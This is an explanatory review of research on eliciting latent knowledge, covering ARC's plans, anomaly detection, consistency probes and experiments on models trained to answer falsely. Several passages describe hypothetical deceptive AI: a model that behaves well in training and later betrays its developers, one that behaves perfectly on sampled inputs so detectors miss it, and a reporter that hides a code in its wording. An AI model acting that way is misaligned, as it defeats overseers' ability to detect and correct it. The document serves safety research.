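Christiano and colleagues thought there was a good chance that narrow ELK would be enough, even though an honest answer about a chair or a diamond doesn't tell people what an AI should do with the future. They reasoned that if AI keeps people safe and gives them room to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. They also saw little need to settle borderline cases of whether people are alive and healthy, because something has already gone wrong if such cases arise.

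They sketched a way for an AI to choose actions on this basis, a form of what they call indirect normativity:

1. The AI considers many possible futures. In one it locks the door tonight, and in another it leaves it open. Each contains a version of its owner 24 hours from now.
2. The owner asks the AI about these people and picks the one to whom they would most like to hand over the decision, H₁. Someone who missed a meal would probably lose to someone who ate. The owner does not have to work out the long-run consequences.
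3. The AI predicts whom H₁ would choose as H₂, whom H₂ would choose as H₃, and so on for a long time.
4. The AI takes the action that the last person in the chain would like best.

Small mistakes could build up along such a chain. Christiano and colleagues agree, but argue that people already run this risk, since everyone's choices today affect who will be making their choices tomorrow. The AI would also not need to predict people far along the chain in detail. It would mainly need to understand that they would be unhappy to find themselves powerless, and to keep people safe while acquiring resources for them to use later. This assumes that keeping people safe takes relatively few resources, and that people are willing to have AI wait while they decide what they want.

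Manipulation is a harder problem, because narrow ELK treats a clever plan that works for reasons no human understands the same as random noise. Suppose a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips picks a ten-second advert for you to watch. Five years later you decide, apparently after honest reflection, to devote your life to making paperclips. An AI that answers every ordinary question truthfully could still fail to warn you, and the last person in the chain might approve.

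As a defence, Christiano and colleagues propose comparing many versions of you who watched different adverts. Beforehand, you would have had no strong preference among the adverts. If nearly all of these versions think the paperclip future is bad, the AI can discount the one who disagrees, without anyone understanding how that version's advert worked.

But the unusual version of you is not always the corrupted one. If most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad, the average version of you would be mad, and the sane one breathing ordinary air would be the exception. Christiano and colleagues would therefore give extra weight to conditions like those humans have adapted to. The AI must also reason about actions that an adversary might have taken but didn't, and they thought it fairly plausible that this would remain an open problem even after someone had solved narrow ELK.

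A broader version of ELK could avoid the need to compare possible selves by having the AI tell people when something they wouldn't approve of is influencing their decisions. Christiano and colleagues doubted that the strategies in their report could do this. If the comparison doesn't work, there is a good case for seeking methods that could scale to the broader problem.

Even with a perfect version of the whole plan, an AI trained to pursue the resulting goal might behave well in training and seek power once deployed. Christiano and colleagues expected work on ELK to help with this problem too, because both problems require training that selects an honest model over a dishonest one that scores equally well.

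### The sharp left turn

Soares doubted that a reporter would last long enough for any of this to matter. His post presented the case for ELK through an imaginary version of the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed that developers train a reporter alongside a growing AI, use it to detect the first signs of deception, and then train the deception away.

Soares's first objection was that an AI's most important new abilities might not come from gradient descent. Humans owe much of their technological knowledge to culture, which accumulated far faster than their genes changed. If an AI improved in a similar way, developers might be unable to correct its bad behaviour quickly with further training, even if the reporter had exposed it.

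Christiano replied that ARC already thought about such cases, in which an AI might search for good policies internally, contain competing ways of thinking, reason about how to think better, or build new kinds of AI. He thought that aligning an internal search would be much like aligning gradient descent, except that developers could not reach the search directly and would have to train the model to align it. For an AI that redesigns its own thinking, the hope was that an already aligned AI would try to stay aligned. This is a weak answer to someone who doubts that the alignment would survive the change. Christiano and colleagues had been unsure whether ontology mismatch made up 50% or 5% of ELK's remaining difficulty, because they had only a rough hope for handling models that learn or search internally.

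Another commenter gave the kind of concrete example Christiano had asked for. A language model with fixed parameters might keep notes, test its ideas, and use the results to write itself better prompts. Without further gradient descent, the system could become much more capable, and too capable for a reporter with fixed parameters to keep up with.

Soares's second objection was that the AI's concepts might suddenly become unreadable. Someone scanning our ancestors' brains throughout their evolution could decode the visual system and follow what our ancestors saw. Once our ancestors invented language and abstract mathematics, those tools would be of little use for understanding their thoughts about topology. A reporter that could still understand the AI's concepts would have to be very capable itself, and developers would then need a way to keep it honest through its own sharp left turn. Soares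 concluded that the plan mostly assumed the hard problem away.

Christiano thought this either amounted to saying that ELK might be unsolvable or repeated the first objection. ARC pictured starting with a reporter that worked and asking how to find another good one after each small step of training, rather than having a separate AI decipher a finished alien mind. Christiano argued that Soares's account was too vague to test against that picture because it did not describe what the AI would be computing when the reporter lost track of it.

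## Where did the research go next, and what have experiments shown?

After the prize contest, ARC turned from penalising large or slow reporters to asking why a reporter's answers fit together. Christiano and colleagues had described this idea in an appendix to their 2021 report, where they said it was probably the approach that excited them most. People expect answers to follow certain patterns, such as that a diamond in the room at minute 10 is usually still there at minute 11. The direct translator and the human simulator can both give answers that fit these patterns. The direct translator's answers fit because the predictor itself represents the diamond as persisting, while the human simulator searches for a story that a person would find coherent.

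If trainers could trace these reasons, they might be able to tell the reporters apart. The crudest reason to believe that the answers are consistent is that someone ran the whole model on many inputs and checked. A better reason could be very short, such as that one neuron stands for the diamond at minute 10, another stands for the diamond at minute 11, and a strong connection joins them. Christiano and colleagues hoped to train a reporter together with a reason for its consistency. They wanted to prefer reasons that were simple or that rested on facts about the predictor, but they admitted that they couldn't say what a "reason" was.

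### Explanations weaker than proofs

ARC wanted something like the rough arguments mathematicians use to guess an answer before they can prove it, since nobody expects to prove from a network's weights that diamonds stay where they are. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) started from the rule that two quantities count as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. They looked for a "heuristic estimator", a procedure that takes a quantity and some arguments about it and returns a best guess.

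Suppose a vault's camera shows the diamond in 72% of forecasts, and a pressure plate under the diamond registers the right weight in 72%. The estimator has to approximate how often both happen (the numbers are illustrative).

| Argument supplied | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 × 0.72 | 51.8% |
| Both sensors respond to the diamond, which stays in 80% of forecasts, and each then works 90% of the time | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 64.8% |
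| The sensors share a power supply and always fail together | 0.8 × 0.9 | 72% |

The estimate in the second row still assumes that the sensors fail independently, and the third row corrects this. Further information can overturn an estimate in this way, but not a proof. Someone could also mislead the estimator by mentioning only the correlations that push the answer up. Christiano and colleagues' main open problem was whether any estimator could accept the sound arguments without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

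### Flagging the wrong reason

In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Christiano explained how such arguments might be used in the SmartVault example. This approach no longer needs a reporter that can answer questions. Developers collect cases in which they trust that the diamond really stayed in the vault, and find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond in those cases. When the predictor makes the same forecast for a new plan, they check whether that explanation applies.

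In the trusted cases, the explanation might be that the camera picks up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the picture stays the same but the atoms change, so the explanation fails and the detector flags the plan. The detector would flag even an atom-for-atom replica, because diamonds normally last when small disturbances can't rearrange their atoms, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to restore the same arrangement.

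A real predictor may have many reasons for expecting a diamond on camera, and some tampering may have slipped into the trusted cases. ARC dealt with this by setting a limit on the share of trusted cases that involve tampering. Suppose the diamond looks safe in 95% of the trusted cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 4.5% because the vault stops a thief, and in 0.5% because of tampering. The developers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that the bad ones account for less than 1% of the cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of the cases could therefore be the full list of good ones, so the detector flags a new case if even one such set fails to explain why the diamond looks safe.

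With these numbers, the first two reasons, which don't involve tampering, cover 99.5% of the trusted cases, so the detector flags tampering. It doesn't flag a stopped thief, because the other reasons cover only 95.5%. But if the vault had stopped a thief in only 0.5% of the trusted cases, the detector would flag a successful defence as well. Christiano considered this the more severe kind of false alarm, since people want a powerful AI partly for solutions nobody has seen before. One reader commented that important cases typically involve wanting things done for unusual reasons.

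Christiano suggested a fix that uses two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate. Whether nobody comes or the vault's defences stop a thief, the two readings agree because the diamond is safe. If a thief fakes both readings, they agree for some other reason. A detector could therefore look for the earliest point where the causes of the two readings meet, and accept a new defence as long as it works through that point. ARC put this idea aside until it knew more about what its explanations would look like.

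The same method might catch an AI that behaves well in training only to avoid correction and then turns on its developers, because its good behaviour and its betrayal would have different internal causes. Flagging the betrayal helps only if the developers can still stop it, and in some high-stakes situations even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

### Can anyone find the explanations?

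The plan had three parts: define an explanation, find explanations for what a model does, and check whether they cover a new case. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* describes finding explanations as the main technical risk, because there was no simple argument for why it should be feasible.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, left very skeptical. ARC supported Matolcsi's series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), and recommended it to its readers. One objection uses the example of a language model that predicts "Obama" after "Barack". Nothing about the network explains this, except that the name appears in the data. ARC would have to accept some such regularities as brute facts. But then it might also accept "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to" as a brute fact, and could fail to detect a deceptive model.

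Matolcsi also expected constant false alarms. Suppose a thief sends a swarm of nanobots, and the vault's AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. It's hard to see how a detector could classify this as "the usual reason" and still flag tampering. Matolcsi suspected that even a slightly different drill might set off the alarm, though colleagues expected it would take something more outlandish. And an AI that always does whatever will gain it power later might betray people for the same reason it previously helped them, so the detector could miss the betrayal.

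ARC had one more idea, which relies on tampering being fragile. If you remove half of an honest AI's actions, the thief may get away, but both cameras will show an empty pedestal. If you do the same to a tampering AI, one camera may show a diamond while the other doesn't. Matolcsi found this clever, but raised an objection that ARC had no answer to. The test would also flag an honest AI that was defending the cameras against a tampering thief, because the pictures would disagree there too if half the cameras lost their protection.

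By then, ARC had moved to a more concrete goal. A visitor wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that ELK made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. The new goal is to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights, at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same amount of time. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why with an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and each holds once in a million runs. Finding the combined rate by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but someone who knows that the conditions are independent can measure each rate separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

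ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. It is roughly that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that makes such estimates possible. An algorithm will read the explanation, so no human has to understand it. The algorithm is not allowed to assume that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, the algorithm may count only those hundred until it has an explanation that covers the rest, whereas someone relying on sampling would guess that the network always outputs 1. This restriction matters because a deceptive model could behave perfectly on every input that anyone samples.

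ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) reports progress on part of this. For simple layered networks with random weights, ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling on average by tracking how the statistics of the inputs change from one layer to the next. Unlike the networks people worry about, however, random networks have not learned anything. ARC had no non-trivial example that it fully understood of identifying learned structure and feeding it into the estimates. Anomaly detection was "mostly on the back burner". The post's author, who was not speaking for the whole organisation, could not begin to say how it would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could.

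ARC also replied to Matolcsi in 2026. It no longer plans to treat any fact about a computation as inexplicable. It would take only facts about the outside world from data, and it prefers simpler ones. The fact that the word "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple. The claim "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it should not count as a fact about the world. Matolcsi had also asked how ARC would choose which behaviours to explain with its limited effort. ARC now wants one explanation of the whole model, which it hopes to build up during training. For a network with a trillion parameters, the explanation would perhaps have a trillion as well.

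These are good answers to the question of what ARC is trying to do, but they make finding explanations much more ambitious, as ARC acknowledges, and they do little about the false alarms. An ARC researcher had told Matolcsi in 2025 that false alarms were among the biggest objections. When Christiano returned to ARC in August 2026, he gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He thought it very likely that explanations exist, but put the chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network below 50%. If the approach was going to fail, he thought there was a good chance ARC would know within six to twelve months.

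### Looking for truth without labels

Other researchers worked directly with language models. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye, Klein and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using any human labels, since the human errors in them favour a human simulator. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

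They take a question and write it out twice, once with the answer "yes" (x⁺) and once with "no" (x⁻). The language model reads both versions, and a small probe turns its internal activity for each into a probability, p, that the statement is true. First they subtract the average activity for all the "yes" versions and for all the "no" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect which word was there. Training then minimises:

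[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises uncertainty. If the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both is consistent, but the loss is 0.25. The loss is 0 if the probe gives 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no", but also if it gives the reverse, so the researchers still have to work out whether a high output means "true" or "false".

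Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, covering tasks such as common-sense reasoning and judging the sentiment of a review. They left one model out of the main comparison because its training had included nine of the datasets. For the other five, the probe averaged 71% accuracy, compared with 67% when they asked the models directly and calibrated the answers. The gain was small, but the probe was trained without any correct answers. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, built its own ELK project on the method.

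Burns and colleagues had argued that few other features in a language model were likely to be as consistent as truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proved that the loss doesn't distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the question. For example, a probe could track whether a film review mentions a banana, giving 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version if the review does, and the reverse if it doesn't. Each pair of probabilities adds up to 1 and none is near 0.5, so the loss is zero. The same is true of a probe that tracks "a human would believe this", the property a solution to ELK most needs to exclude.

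The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, because a simple probe may not be able to read the property from the model's activity. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments, in which the method seemed to find whatever feature stood out most. When they added one of two irrelevant words at random to each film review, the probe often learned to detect the word instead of the sentiment. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it often learned Alice's opinion.

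*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) partly addresses the problem by sorting the pairs into clusters according to the model's internal activity and normalising each cluster separately, which removes some distracting features. This helps with stray words, but it doesn't separate the model's own knowledge from its knowledge of what a character would say. The original accuracy figures apply only to the models and questions tested, whereas Farquhar and colleagues' proof applies to any model because it concerns the loss itself. However, the proof is evidence only against methods that rely on this kind of consistency.

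### Models trained to say false things

To test a probe properly, researchers need a model whose answers differ from what it knows. Mallen, Belrose and colleagues (2023) created such models in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* by fine-tuning language models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on cases where the models answered truthfully and applied them to the cases with "Bob" in the prompt.

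The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a true statement higher than a false one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. The models still represented the correct answers internally, especially in their middle layers, even when their output was wrong. A simple anomaly detector also distinguished untruthful from normal behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

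*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) tested a wider set of detectors. They did well on some tasks, but none was reliable across all the models and tasks. The techniques might be good enough where mistakes do little harm, but probably not yet where mistakes are dangerous. These detectors compared patterns of internal activity rather than using the explanations ARC was looking for, so their failures don't show that ARC's version would fail.

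The successful probes also do not show that the worst case is solvable. Christiano and colleagues had said in 2021 that if a single neuron tracks the diamond, either probing or training can find it. The hard cases are those where a human concept corresponds to an enormously complicated function of the model's internals, and a probe could produce the pattern people hope to see even if the model does not contain it. ARC thought existing models did not pose hard instances of ELK, so it recommended anomaly detection as the better target for experiments.

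In *Eliciting secret knowledge from language models* (October 2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. An AI auditor then tried to guess the secret with various tools. Often the most effective method was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model continue, which requires no access to its internals. This is useful for auditing a chatbot, but it depends on the model being able to put the secret into words easily.

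Newer tools are more like ARC's reporter. Anthropic's index of interpretability research lists Activation Oracles (December 2025), language models trained to answer questions about their own internal activity in plain language. This training approach resembles the first strategy ARC found a counterexample to, and the same worst-case objection applies.

Anthropic has also trained its model Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. An autoencoder learns to compress something and rebuild it from the compressed version, which here is text. Anthropic says its plain-language techniques make unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning easier to detect. Entrants in ARC's contest had proposed a similar scheme, and ARC's counterexample was a reporter that hides a code in its wording. In the worst case, the same objection applies to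 any method that rewards text only for how much can be rebuilt from it, even if today's models turn out to translate faithfully.
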